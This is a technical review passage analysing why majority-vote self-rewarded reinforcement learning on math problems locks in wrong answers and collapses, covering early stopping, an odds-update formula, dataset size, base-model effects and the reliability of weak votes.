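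Fixed labels don't prevent lock-in on individual problems. If the stored answer is wrong, every visit to that problem rewards it, and no later vote can correct it. Fixed labels also give up the advantage that Zuo and colleagues claimed for repeated voting, that a better model produces better labels. That advantage appears to have been small on DAPO, since the fixed labels did about as well. But in a short run with another model, Wilson and Huang found that labels from the frozen base model delivered 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes.

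### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training before accuracy collapsed. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with gold labels, and picked the training step where the model scored highest on them. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak at that step.

The method works because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on every test. The timing is also a clue to what caused the collapse. If many separate wrong answers had taken hold on particular problems, accuracy would be expected to fall at different times on tests of different difficulty. The simultaneous fall on AMC and the much harder AIME looks more like a general change in how the model answers questions.

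Early stopping does not remove the threat of that change, and it gives up any further improvement. On DAPO, it would have kept a model at about 75% of gold training's final performance. It also requires some labels, although 170 take far less work to produce than 17,000.

For several hundred steps, the DAPO run improved in much the same way as gold training on the same problems. The MATH run, which lasted far longer, also matched gold training at first. An observer could not have known from the early accuracy curve that training would need to be stopped, or when. Comparing the early curves would not have revealed the later gap either, because much of gold training's advantage came from improvement after the majority-vote run had peaked.

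The majority-vote reward wouldn't have settled the question either, because it rises whether the model becomes more consistently right or more consistently wrong. In the easy-subset runs it was 0.9 without any loss of accuracy, so an alarm triggered by high reward would have stopped those runs unnecessarily. Divergence from the base model was a better indicator. In the easy runs it was only slightly higher than under gold training, and far below its level in the full DAPO run. But it rose steeply during the collapse, so an observer could have used it to recognize that the model was failing, without getting much warning.

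## What happens to a single problem with a wrong majority

The collapse on DAPO spread across problems, but lock-in can happen on a single problem, where each time a wrong answer wins the vote, it becomes more likely to win again. In March 2026, He and colleagues described this "rich-get-richer" process with a formula, then trained models on single problems to see what happened to wrong answers. Wrong answers to the trained problems mostly stayed wrong. But the same training corrected some of the models' answers to other problems, which the formula doesn't explain.

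### How a vote changes the odds

The formula comes from maximizing the model's expected reward for agreeing with the vote, minus β times its divergence from the model before the step. The positive number β sets how strongly change is penalized. For a fixed reward r, the known solution is to multiply each rollout's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

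A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The step therefore multiplies the probability of every rollout with the majority answer by e^(1/β), and every other rollout by e^0, which is 1. If the majority answer had probability p, the probabilities now add up to p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p. Rescaling gives

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The other answers together now have probability (1 − p) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the denominators:

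new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

where the odds are p / (1 − p). Each step thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. All the other answers shrink in equal proportion, including the correct one.

Suppose each step doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. A wrong answer begins with 45% of the samples, the correct answer has 35%, and many other wrong answers share the remaining 20%. The table compares what happens to the first two answers under majority-vote rewards with what would happen if gold labels rewarded the correct answer instead.

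| Step | Wrong answer, majority vote | Correct answer, majority vote | Wrong answer, gold labels | Correct answer, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 33% | 52% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% | 22% | 68% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% | 13% | 81% |

After ten steps of majority voting, the correct answer would make up less than 0.1% of samples, and only about one in 40 groups of 32 rollouts would contain it. Switching to gold labels at that point would be too late, as it would be after the collapse on DAPO.

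The formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed. Doubling the odds corresponds to a β of about 1.44. In the runs where He and colleagues added a divergence penalty, they set β to 0.005, which would multiply the odds by e^200 in a single exact step. Their default runs have no such penalty and therefore no β, so the formula applies to them only as a description of a model that moves a limited distance at each step.

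The formula also measures divergence from the model just before the step, so the penalty resets at each step. With a penalty for diverging from the base model, like the one Shafayat and colleagues used, the odds would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) only once, provided the majority answer stayed the same and each step reached the optimum. In the example, the wrong answer's probability would stay at 62%. But with β as low as 0.005, that single increase takes it to practically 100%. A penalty strong enough to prevent lock-in would also limit learning on problems where the vote is right.

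### The theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind drive p to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. In the limit, the model produces only solutions that end in that answer, in the same relative proportions as the base model did. If the base model reached the answer by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, the trained model would too.

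For a problem with a wrong majority, the theorem's first assumption means that the wrong answer wins every vote, so the theorem can't show that training never corrects it. To justify the assumption, He and colleagues argue that the most probable answer will win the vote in a large group of rollouts, and that each update then makes this answer more probable, so no rival can overtake it. This is correct for one problem trained alone with exact updates, because the rivals' probabilities all shrink by the same factor.

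With small groups, the vote may not pick the most probable answer. In the example, the correct answer would win the first vote outright about 23% of the time with 32 rollouts and about 30% of the time with eight, the number He and colleagues normally use. One such win would raise its probability from 35% to 52%, and the rich-get-richer process would then favour it. But after one step towards the wrong answer, the correct answer would win the next vote only about 8% of the time with eight rollouts and less than 1% of the time with 32. The outcome on a closely contested problem can therefore depend on luck in the first few votes, while a wrong answer with a large lead is likely to keep it.

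Training on other problems can also break the assumption. All problems share the model's weights, so an update for one can raise or lower the probability of the correct answer to another. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* excludes this possibility from its earlier proposition, dated June 2025. The proof assumes that each possible output has its own independent parameter and that the same answer wins every vote. In such a model, training on one problem can't affect any other, so it can't correct a wrong majority on another problem.

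That proof also has a gap. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* shows that the answer's log-probability keeps rising and can't exceed zero, and concludes that it must reach zero. But a quantity can keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts and level off below zero. The conclusion still holds in that simple model, where the updates don't shrink to zero until the probability reaches 1. He and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their second assumption requires only that the probability rise at each step. In their appendix, they replace it with the stronger assumption that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum.

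The appendix also qualifies the speed of convergence. The theorem gives the rate as e^(−1/β), meaning that each step multiplies the combined share of all the other answers by that number. This holds only if every update reaches the optimum, and only once p is close to 1. In the example, where e^(−1/β) is one half, the other answers' combined share falls from 55% to 38%, 23% and 13%, which is slower than halving at first. If each update covers only a fraction η of the distance, the multiplier near the end is

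1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

With η at 0.1, the other answers' share would shrink by 5% a step instead of 50%, and take about 14 steps to halve. Actual training makes one gradient update at a time and never solves the objective exactly, so the theorem's rate doesn't apply to a real run. Near the end, it is doubtful that the share shrinks by even a fixed minimum fraction each step, because the advantages shrink towards zero as the rollouts come to agree.

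To test their assumptions, He and colleagues picked four MATH-500 problems at random and trained on each one alone for 50 steps, using 1,024 rollouts per step to greatly reduce the role of chance in the vote. The majority answers rose from between 7% and 15% of the rollouts to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and all four kept their majority throughout training.

These runs support convergence but not a constant growth in the odds. On problem 146, the odds grew by about 18% a step over the first ten steps, about 60% a step between steps 15 and 20, and about 14% a step from then on. The test conditions also favour the stability assumption, because very large groups make a lucky vote unlikely and training on a single problem rules out help from other problems. At least two of the four majority answers were probably correct as well, since in another experiment the model answered problems 146 and 262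 correctly from the start.

### Training on one problem at a time

That other experiment covered more problems but set rewards without a vote. He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without post-training, on each one separately. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight rollouts per pass. Each rollout's reward was the average log-probability of its tokens, so the highest reward went to the solution whose wording was most predictable to the model.

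Like a majority vote, this reward comes entirely from the model's own preferences. But two rollouts with the same answer can earn different rewards, and a fluent solution can earn the highest reward even if no other rollout reaches the same answer. The results therefore apply to majority voting only by analogy.

He and colleagues tracked whether the model's greedy answer and its highest-reward rollout were correct on each problem. The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already gave. With so few problems, the true share that would switch could be from about 3% to 31%.

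The three changes followed which rollouts received the highest reward. On problems 76 and 131, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct, and training changed the greedy answer to match. On problem 420, the greedy answer was right at first, but the highest reward sometimes went to a correct rollout and sometimes to a wrong one, and the model gradually settled on a wrong answer. On problems 222 and 422, the greedy answer was wrong and the highest reward nearly always went to a wrong rollout, so the model stayed wrong and became more confident.

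In both corrections, then, the reward already favoured the right answer, even though greedy decoding didn't produce it, so the model didn't have to overcome a wrong reward. The same can happen with majority voting. Greedy decoding follows one path, while a vote adds up all the paths that lead to an answer. A correct answer that the model can reach in many ways may therefore win the vote without being the greedy answer. Training on the vote would then correct the greedy answer, but the pseudo-label would have been right already.

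Problem 420 illustrates the opposite risk. A model that starts with the correct greedy answer can lose it if the reward is inconsistent, so the number of correct greedy answers before training doesn't show how many will remain correct.

### Wrong rewards that corrected other problems

He and colleagues next tested whether training on errors harms performance on other problems. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest reward mostly went to a wrong rollout. They trained the model on each of the six alone, again for 100 passes with the token-probability reward, and tested it on two other problems, 76 and 131. The rewarded answers on the training problems stayed mostly wrong, but the model's greedy answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

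The choice of test problems makes this less surprising. Problems 76 and 131 were the two that had turned from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's most predictable solutions to them were already usually correct, so a general shift towards predictable solutions would be enough to fix both. These were the only test problems, and the model didn't already solve either, so the experiment can't show whether training on a wrong answer also spoils correct answers, as an inconsistent reward did on problem 420.

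Still, the result rules out the simple account of sharpening in which training only raises the probability of whichever token was already most likely at every step. If that were all training did, the model's greedy answers would never change. The answers to problems 76 and 131 did change, so training on an unrelated problem must have altered which token was most likely at some point in each solution, which means that something more general than the wrong answer carried over.

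He and colleagues then ran a harder test with actual majority voting. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, used the gold labels to find problems where the majority answer was wrong, and kept those where that wrong answer made up more than 40% of the samples. They trained on 32 of these problems, with all 32 in every batch, following the setup of their other 32-problem runs, which lasted 600 steps.

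The votes during training used only eight rollouts, so a correct answer could occasionally win by luck. In a few early steps, one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were correct. After step 100, none were, so every positive advantage went to a wrong answer, and no problem recovered. Meanwhile, the majority-vote reward climbed as the model's answers to each problem converged.

The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC nevertheless rose during the run. A model can improve on new problems while training on pseudo-labels that are almost all wrong, at least with 32 problems and over a run of this length. As in the first test-time runs, some of the improvement may have come from finishing solutions with a readable answer rather than from better mathematics. Training on the same 32 problems with random rewards would help separate these effects.

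He et al. conclude that small training sets avoid collapse, and they recommend test-time training as a safe use of the method. It is safe in the sense that the model keeps its general ability, but the model can still get the trained questions wrong. A user who trained the model on these 32 problems to get answers to them would have received 32 confident errors, and could not have detected them from the better scores on AIME and AMC.

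The 32 problems are also an extreme selection. A wrong answer with more than 40% of the samples is hard to replace, and many wrong majorities are much weaker. The experiment shows that lock-in happens under real voting, but not what share of ordinary wrong majorities would lock in.

### Why errors stay while other answers improve

He and colleagues attribute the absence of collapse to localized overfitting. They suggest that a model trained on only 32 problems can learn a separate answer to each without changing how it approaches everything else. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps of training on 32 randomly chosen DAPO problems, the model's divergence from the base model was only 0.057.

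A divergence of 0.057 is compatible with large changes in how the model answers, because the figure seems to be an average per token. If a model's majority answer goes from 30% of samples to all of them, the divergence over whole solutions must be at least ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Spread over several hundred tokens, that minimum is far less than 0.057 per token.

Localized overfitting is also an incomplete explanation, because the AIME and AMC scores rose. They would have stayed the same if training had changed only the answers to the 32 problems. The updates must have had one effect specific to each trained problem, which made its wrong answer more common, and another shared across problems, which raised the scores.

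The shared effect plausibly comes from the difference between the rollouts that win the vote and those that lose. A popular wrong answer often results from one common mistake, such as overlooking a case, in an otherwise sound solution. The losing rollouts include the rare correct ones, but also solutions that broke off, lost track of a number or never reached an answer. Making the popular error more likely than all of these could strengthen habits that help on problems where the model doesn't make that mistake. None of the experiments tests this directly.

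An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose the correct answer to a problem starts out half as common as the leading wrong answer, a ratio of 0.5. Each time the model trains on that problem, the specific effect divides this ratio by 1.10. At every step, including those on other problems, the shared effect multiplies it by 1.02. The table shows the result after 100 steps.

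| How often the model trains on the problem | Correct answers for each wrong one after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| At every step | About 1 for every 3,800 |
| Twice | About 3 |
| Never | About 3.6 |

The shared effect is weaker than the specific effect, but it acts at every step. If training includes the problem at every step, the specific effect outweighs the shared one and the model settles on the wrong answer. If training includes the problem only twice, the correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one, even though the wrong answer was rewarded both times.

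Measurements fit this account. Wilson and Huang found that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In a run on a single problem, that gradient is the whole update, so no other problem's gradient can counteract a wrong vote. The 32-problem run falls between these cases, but it trained the model on the same problems hundreds of times. Wilson and Huang expect self-generated labels to fail under such repetition because the errors accumulate. On problems outside the training set, by contrast, they found that wrong majorities became correct about three times as often as resampling alone would produce.

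The shared effect can also be harmful. In an extreme test of their formula, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and took the votes once. They then made 1,024 updates, one problem at a time, without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. They took this to confirm that training can reach the formula's optimum. But the run had only about one update per problem, so it is hard to see how it could have taught the model 1,024 separate answers. A change common to all the problems seems more likely, and the zero scores on other test sets also support this explanation.

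Shafayat and colleagues had also fixed the votes in advance, and their training stayed stable, but they kept sampling new rollouts from the current model. Fixing the labels is therefore not enough to protect a model when the rollouts are also out of date. Updates computed from old rollouts keep pushing the model away from answers it may no longer give and towards solutions it may already produce every time, and nothing stops them. When fresh rollouts for a problem all give the same answer, the problem drops out of the update, which limits how much a locked-in error can keep changing the shared weights.

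## How the model and the number of problems set the time of collapse

Training on 32 problems locked in wrong answers without lowering the model's scores elsewhere, while Shafayat and colleagues' run on 17,000 problems ended with the model giving the same answer to every problem. To find out what decides when a run fails, He and colleagues also ran majority voting at the larger scale, varying the training settings, the number of problems and the base model. They use "collapse" both for a decline in true accuracy and for the complete failure that follows, which can come many steps later.

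### A decline within the first pass

The main run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for diverging from the base model. One pass through the data takes about 266 steps. A second run used the same settings with gold labels. He et al. tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers per question.

At first, majority voting matched gold training on all three tests and sometimes beat it. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. The changes in this first pass were modest, with both runs staying between roughly 24% and 36% on AMC and neither getting far above 10% on AIME 2024. The decline was partial and much milder than the breakdown Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO. In a separate measurement, the same model failed completely at step 280.

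Entropy fell faster than in gold training, whereas it rose steeply at the turning point in Shafayat and colleagues' run. A rule that used the direction of entropy to detect collapse would therefore have failed in one of the two runs.

### How far tuning delayed it

He and colleagues then varied four settings one at a time. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, had a moderate effect. At 0.6 and 0.8 the model sharpened quickly and its label accuracy became unstable. At 1.2 it stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak, so they kept the default of 1.0.

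Mini-batch size mattered much more. Each step collects rollouts for 64 problems, and by default the algorithm makes one update from all of them. With smaller mini-batches, it makes several updates from the same rollouts, so the later updates use votes from an earlier version of the model. With mini-batches of one problem, the model collapsed within 20 steps, which He and colleagues attribute to the outdated votes. But the number of updates could also be the cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Each of those steps makes 64 updates, so 20 steps make up to 1,280, several times as many as the default run makes in a full pass.

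A penalty for diverging from the base model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic. The only strength tested was β = 0.005. The paper's formula allows almost complete lock-in at that strength, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with four or eight stayed stable for the whole pass. This is surprising if more votes should give better labels. He and colleagues suggest that a larger group strengthens the signal for the majority answer, but in their formula each step multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on group size. A likelier reason is that a wrong answer that the model favours seldom loses a large vote by chance.

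Finally, they combined the settings that had helped and trained for longer. Training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through the data.

He et al. conclude that the "model prior", meaning how well a model's confidence matches correctness before training, determines the timing of collapse "rather than engineering choices". Their results support a narrower claim, because the base model and the training settings both clearly affect the timing. Changing the base model under fixed settings moved collapse from 34 steps to 383. Changing the settings for one model moved it from within 180 steps to about 1,000, even if the run with the smallest mini-batches is left out, though no combination they tried prevented collapse.

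Most rewards based on the model's confidence instead of votes also eventually failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text, which a model can predict with near certainty. Self-certainty, which rewards a model for strongly preferring a few tokens at each position, was the exception. Training with it hardly collapsed at any number of rollouts, but improved the model very little.

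Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, but not with majority voting. The best early scores came at about steps 30 to 50. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell, and responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Gold training reached 15.1% when it started from the step-50 checkpoint of the self-certainty run, close to the 15.4% it reached from scratch, but only 12.0% when it started from step 105.

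### Between 128 and 512 problems

DAPO-17k differs from the small test sets in earlier experiments in both size and difficulty, so He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO-17k to isolate the effect of size. Every run used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 32 problems per step for 600 steps, so the model saw each problem more often when the subset was smaller.

| Problems in the subset | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
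|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

They ran the three smallest problem sets with three random seeds each. The 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. So for this model and these problems, the limit is between 128 and 512 problems, at least over 600 steps.

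Repetition can't be the main cause of collapse here either. With 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times without collapsing, but with 16,384 it collapsed after training on most of them only once or twice.

The subsets also help explain why Shafayat and colleagues' model stayed stable on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,700 problems. Here, models trained on random subsets of 2,048 and 8,192 problems both collapsed after a similar total amount of training. The models and settings differ, but this suggests that the smaller set alone didn't keep their model stable and that the easier problems helped. The limit of a few hundred problems probably doesn't apply to easier sets, since Zuo and colleagues trained on all 500 problems of MATH-500 and saw large gains.

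A run can be stable even when the model settles on wrong answers to most of its training problems. In the 32-problem run, the majority-vote reward approached 1, so nearly all the rollouts for each problem gave the same answer. But the share of correct rollouts on the training problems stayed below about 30%, so that answer must have been wrong for at least two thirds of the 32 problems.

He et al. attribute the stable runs to localized overfitting and the collapses to a change in the model's general behaviour. Divergence from the base model was about twice as high after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. This is consistent with their account, but a collapsed model would have diverged further whatever the cause of the collapse.

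Shafayat and colleagues' conjecture that training on a small set stops by itself before a shared answer can spread would also fit. With 512 problems, the model returns to each one only every 16 steps, so updates on the other problems have time to push it towards a shared answer before it has settled on an answer to that problem. The same number of steps therefore doesn't mean the same amount of learning. The two explanations are compatible, and Ding's later theory derives a critical number of problems from a similar competition between separate and shared answers.

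A comparison across four whole datasets, from 8,000 to 56,000 problems, is harder to interpret because each run made one pass through its dataset, so the runs on the largest sets took several times as many steps. By the end, the runs on the two largest sets had clearly declined, while those on the smaller sets were still steady or rising.

He and colleagues also compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on DAPO-17k, using 40 problems per step in both. On AMC, the majority-vote reward and true accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose too. On DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. They therefore advise using majority voting on small test sets, although the two datasets differ in difficulty as well as size. True accuracy on AMC also stayed below 60% as the rollouts came to agree, so they agreed on a wrong answer for at least 16 of the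 40 problems.

### Which base models lasted longest

He and colleagues compared two pairs of models using the same training set, DAPO-17k. Each pair consists of a base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate written solutions or responses.

| Model | Type | Result under majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned | Reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
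| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned | Improved at first, collapsed later |

Fine-tuning helped in both families, but only the Qwen version avoided collapse for the whole run, which lasted about one pass. Lasting one pass doesn't show that a model will never collapse, because the main Qwen3 run took about one pass to fail completely, and tuned runs lasted for nearly four.

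Both base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. He et al. take this as evidence against the idea that high entropy protects a model by keeping its reasoning varied. A comparison of two pairs shows at most that high entropy isn't enough to protect a model.

In a wider comparison of 11 models, the mathematical and DeepSeek versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed stable, while the base and general instruction-following versions reached full agreement by step 180. Every Llama version collapsed, first the base model, then the mathematical, the fine-tuned and finally the instruction-following version. The instruction-following version therefore failed early in the Qwen family but lasted longest in the Llama family. The content of a model's extra training may matter more than whether it had any.

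The effect of size is also unclear. In this comparison, the smaller models lasted longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models fit wrong rewards faster. But in their own list of collapse steps for seven models, Qwen3-8B-Base lasted longer than Qwen3-1.7B-Base (383 steps against 280), and Qwen2.5-7B lasted longer than Qwen2.5-1.5B (245 against 221).

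### Collapse as a test of the base model

That list comes from a proposal by He and colleagues to use collapse to predict which base model will improve most from gold training. They suggest training each candidate with majority-vote rewards until it collapses, and preferring the one that lasts longest. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%.

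They compared it with the gain in AIME 2024 accuracy from one pass of gold training on DAPO-17k. They also tested an alternative predictor that requires no training, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Base model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from gold training | pass@256 minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
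| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Apart from one tie, models that lasted longer gained more from gold training. The correlation calculated from these figures is 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the pass@k measure. The two are plausibly connected because both kinds of training depend on the model often producing correct answers. Gold training always rewards those answers, while majority voting rewards them only when they are the most common.

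#### Whether the measure needs gold labels

Finding the Model Collapse Step requires gold labels for at least a sample of the training problems, because reward accuracy can't be calculated without them. He and colleagues write that the measure needs no gold labels, but that is true only of the training itself. Their slides from April 2026 give the same summary of the measure without the claim about labels.

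It seems possible to time collapse without gold labels. If even one of the 64 problems in a step has a correct majority answer, all its rollouts get the right reward, so reward accuracy is at least 1/64, or 1.6%. It can fall below 1% only when every majority answer in the batch is wrong and almost no rollout gives any other wrong answer. Correct answers have practically disappeared by then, so nearly all the rollouts must agree with the majority answer to their problem, and the majority-vote reward, which can be measured without gold labels, must be close to 1. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B run, this reward reached its maximum by about step 180 and reward accuracy was near zero by about step 200, so the two measures would have given similar times of collapse. Counting the different majority answers in a batch would again distinguish collapse from agreement on a separate answer to each problem. He and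 colleagues did not test this method.

The 1% threshold also means that the measure marks the end of collapse. In He and colleagues' main run, test accuracy was already declining while reward accuracy was still above 40%, although they describe the measure as the point where reinforcement turns from helpful to harmful.

The threshold wouldn't work for training on multiple-choice questions. A model that answered A to every four-option question would be right about a quarter of the time, so its reward accuracy would stay near 25% even after complete collapse. He and colleagues criticize pass@k because guessing inflates it on such questions, but their measure would need a different threshold there.

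#### What the measure costs

He and colleagues estimate that testing all seven models takes 1.19 billion tokens, while gold training takes 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. Both totals assume that every response uses the full limit of about 7,000 tokens. The testing total also assumes 32 problems per step. With the default of 64, it would double, and gold training would take 2.8 times as many tokens as testing.

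He and colleagues reached the estimate of 1.19 billion tokens by using mini-batches of one problem, which cut the total number of steps to collapse from the table's 1,363 to 662. The models then collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. If these figures follow the order of the table, as they appear to, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B dropped from 160 steps to 19 and became indistinguishable from OLMo and Llama, although it gained several times as much from gold training. This version of the test takes less compute but is less accurate, as its correlation falls to 0.84, hardly better than the 0.81 for pass@k.

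Measuring pass@k also takes less compute than either version. Sampling 256 answers from each of seven models to each of AIME's 30 problems takes at most about 0.4 billion tokens under the same assumption, and only those 30 problems need gold labels.

#### How much seven models can show

Seven models are enough to suggest a relationship but too few to measure it precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.91 from seven points is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.99. For pass@k, the range is about 0.14 to 0.97. These ranges overlap too much to establish which predictor is better.

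The models are also not very independent. Five of the seven belong to the Qwen family, and the other two barely improved under gold training and failed almost at once. All have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The pattern still holds within the Qwen family, with a correlation of 0.94 for the collapse step and 0.67 for pass@k, but these figures come from only five models and depend heavily on Qwen3-8B-Base. He and colleagues did not compare the measure with simpler ones, such as the accuracy of the base model or of its first votes, which might predict the gains from gold training equally well.

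The collapse step may not be repeatable, which is a more direct reason for doubt. In the comparison of 11 models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was one of the stable ones, with a majority-vote reward between 0.3 and 0.6 throughout the pass. In the list of seven, the same model failed completely at step 160, before the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results can't both be typical of the model unless the settings differed in some way that mattered. Similarly, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 20 steps in the tuning experiments with mini-batches of one, but the list of 662 steps seems to put its collapse at step 172. Running each model several times would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

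The claim is therefore promising for small models, mostly Qwen, trained on this dataset, but it has not been tested beyond them. A sensible next step would be to fix the threshold and settings in advance, then predict the gains of models not used to develop the measure.

### Whether early gains warn of collapse

In these data, early gains do not predict collapse. On DAPO-17k, the majority-vote run at first improved as fast as the gold run, but only the majority-vote run later declined. The fine-tuned Llama model also improved before it collapsed, while the run on AMC 2023 improved and then levelled off. He and colleagues did not measure whether larger early gains go with earlier or later collapse.

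The features of a run known before training were more informative about when it would collapse than its early results. Collapse came earlier with a large set of hard problems, many rollouts per problem, small mini-batches or a Llama base model. Researchers have since looked for a warning during training in how often the majority answers to individual problems change.

The correlation of 0.91 is across base models, between the time at which each collapses under majority-vote training and the improvement that gold training would produce in a fresh copy. A developer learns the collapse time only after the run has failed, so they can use it to help choose a model for gold training but not to predict collapse during that run.

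He and colleagues suggest using short collapse runs to decide when to stop a longer one. This would work only if a step count measured under one set of settings carried over to another. In their own experiments, changing the settings moved a single model's collapse by hundreds of steps, so a developer would need to recalibrate the stopping point for each configuration or hold out some problems with gold labels, as Shafayat and colleagues did.

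## Weak votes on hard problems

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard training problems make collapse happen sooner, and their runs on easier subsets of DAPO were consistent with this. Weak votes may be part of the reason. On a hard problem, the majority answer often has only a small share of the rollouts, and an answer with so little support is often wrong. GRPO then gives each of the few rollouts behind it an unusually large advantage. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the harm from these votes using only information from the model's own rollouts. Some of these methods help with weak votes, but none can detect a wrong answer that most of the rollouts share.

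### How often a weak majority is right

On hard problems, the model seldom reaches the correct answer, and its wrong answers may vary widely. The winning answer may then have only a few votes and lead the next by just one. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how the size of a majority relates to its accuracy. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and from OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training. In both models, majorities with few votes were right much less often than large ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base after 510 steps of training with part of their method, the chance that the majority answer was correct fell "almost linearly" as its vote count shrank. The relationship may not be linear before this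 training.

Pass@64 was much higher than the accuracy of the majority answer, so the vote often chose a wrong answer even when at least one rollout was correct. But at the very lowest vote counts, the chance that at least one rollout was correct also dropped steeply. On those problems, any rule that picks a label from the rollouts will usually pick a wrong one.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that across benchmarks, too, the share of questions with a wrong majority "rises sharply with difficulty". The measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite fits this pattern, with far more wrong majorities on AIME than on MATH-500. To address this, Liao and colleagues run code to check the rollouts, which adds evidence from outside the vote.

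### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates two possible causes of a wrong majority answer, which it calls finite-rollout variation and population-majority bias. In finite-rollout variation, the sample is too small and the vote misses the model's most likely answer. In population-majority bias, the most likely answer is itself wrong.

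Their formula covers problems with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that the sampled vote misses the model's most likely answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

- V, if the most likely answer is right
- 1 − V, if the most likely answer is wrong

With m rollouts that are each correct with probability ρ > ½, the probability V that the majority vote is wrong is at most e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²), so V shrinks exponentially as m grows. The bound is loose. For 51 rollouts and ρ = 60%, it is 36%, about five times the exact value. As in Condorcet's theorem, more rollouts push V towards zero when the most likely answer is right and towards 100% when it is wrong.

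When the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, the majority vote can produce a correct label only by picking a different answer. Reducing variation makes this less likely, so the labels get worse. With more than two possible answers, the vote may pick a different answer that is also wrong, so the formula is no longer exact, but extra rollouts still can't correct the error when the most likely answer is wrong.

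Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 AMC problems with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem. Larger groups made label accuracy and test scores steadier. The opposite happened in experiments by He and colleagues on DAPO-17k, where runs with 16 or 32 rollouts collapsed before runs with four or eight. The results may differ because a larger vote selects the model's most likely answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. The model in the AMC runs already answered correctly in 46.8% of its samples, so its most likely answer was probably right on at least half of the problems. If the most likely answer was wrong more often on DAPO-17k, larger votes would have reinforced wrong answers more consistently.

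### How GRPO magnifies a weak vote

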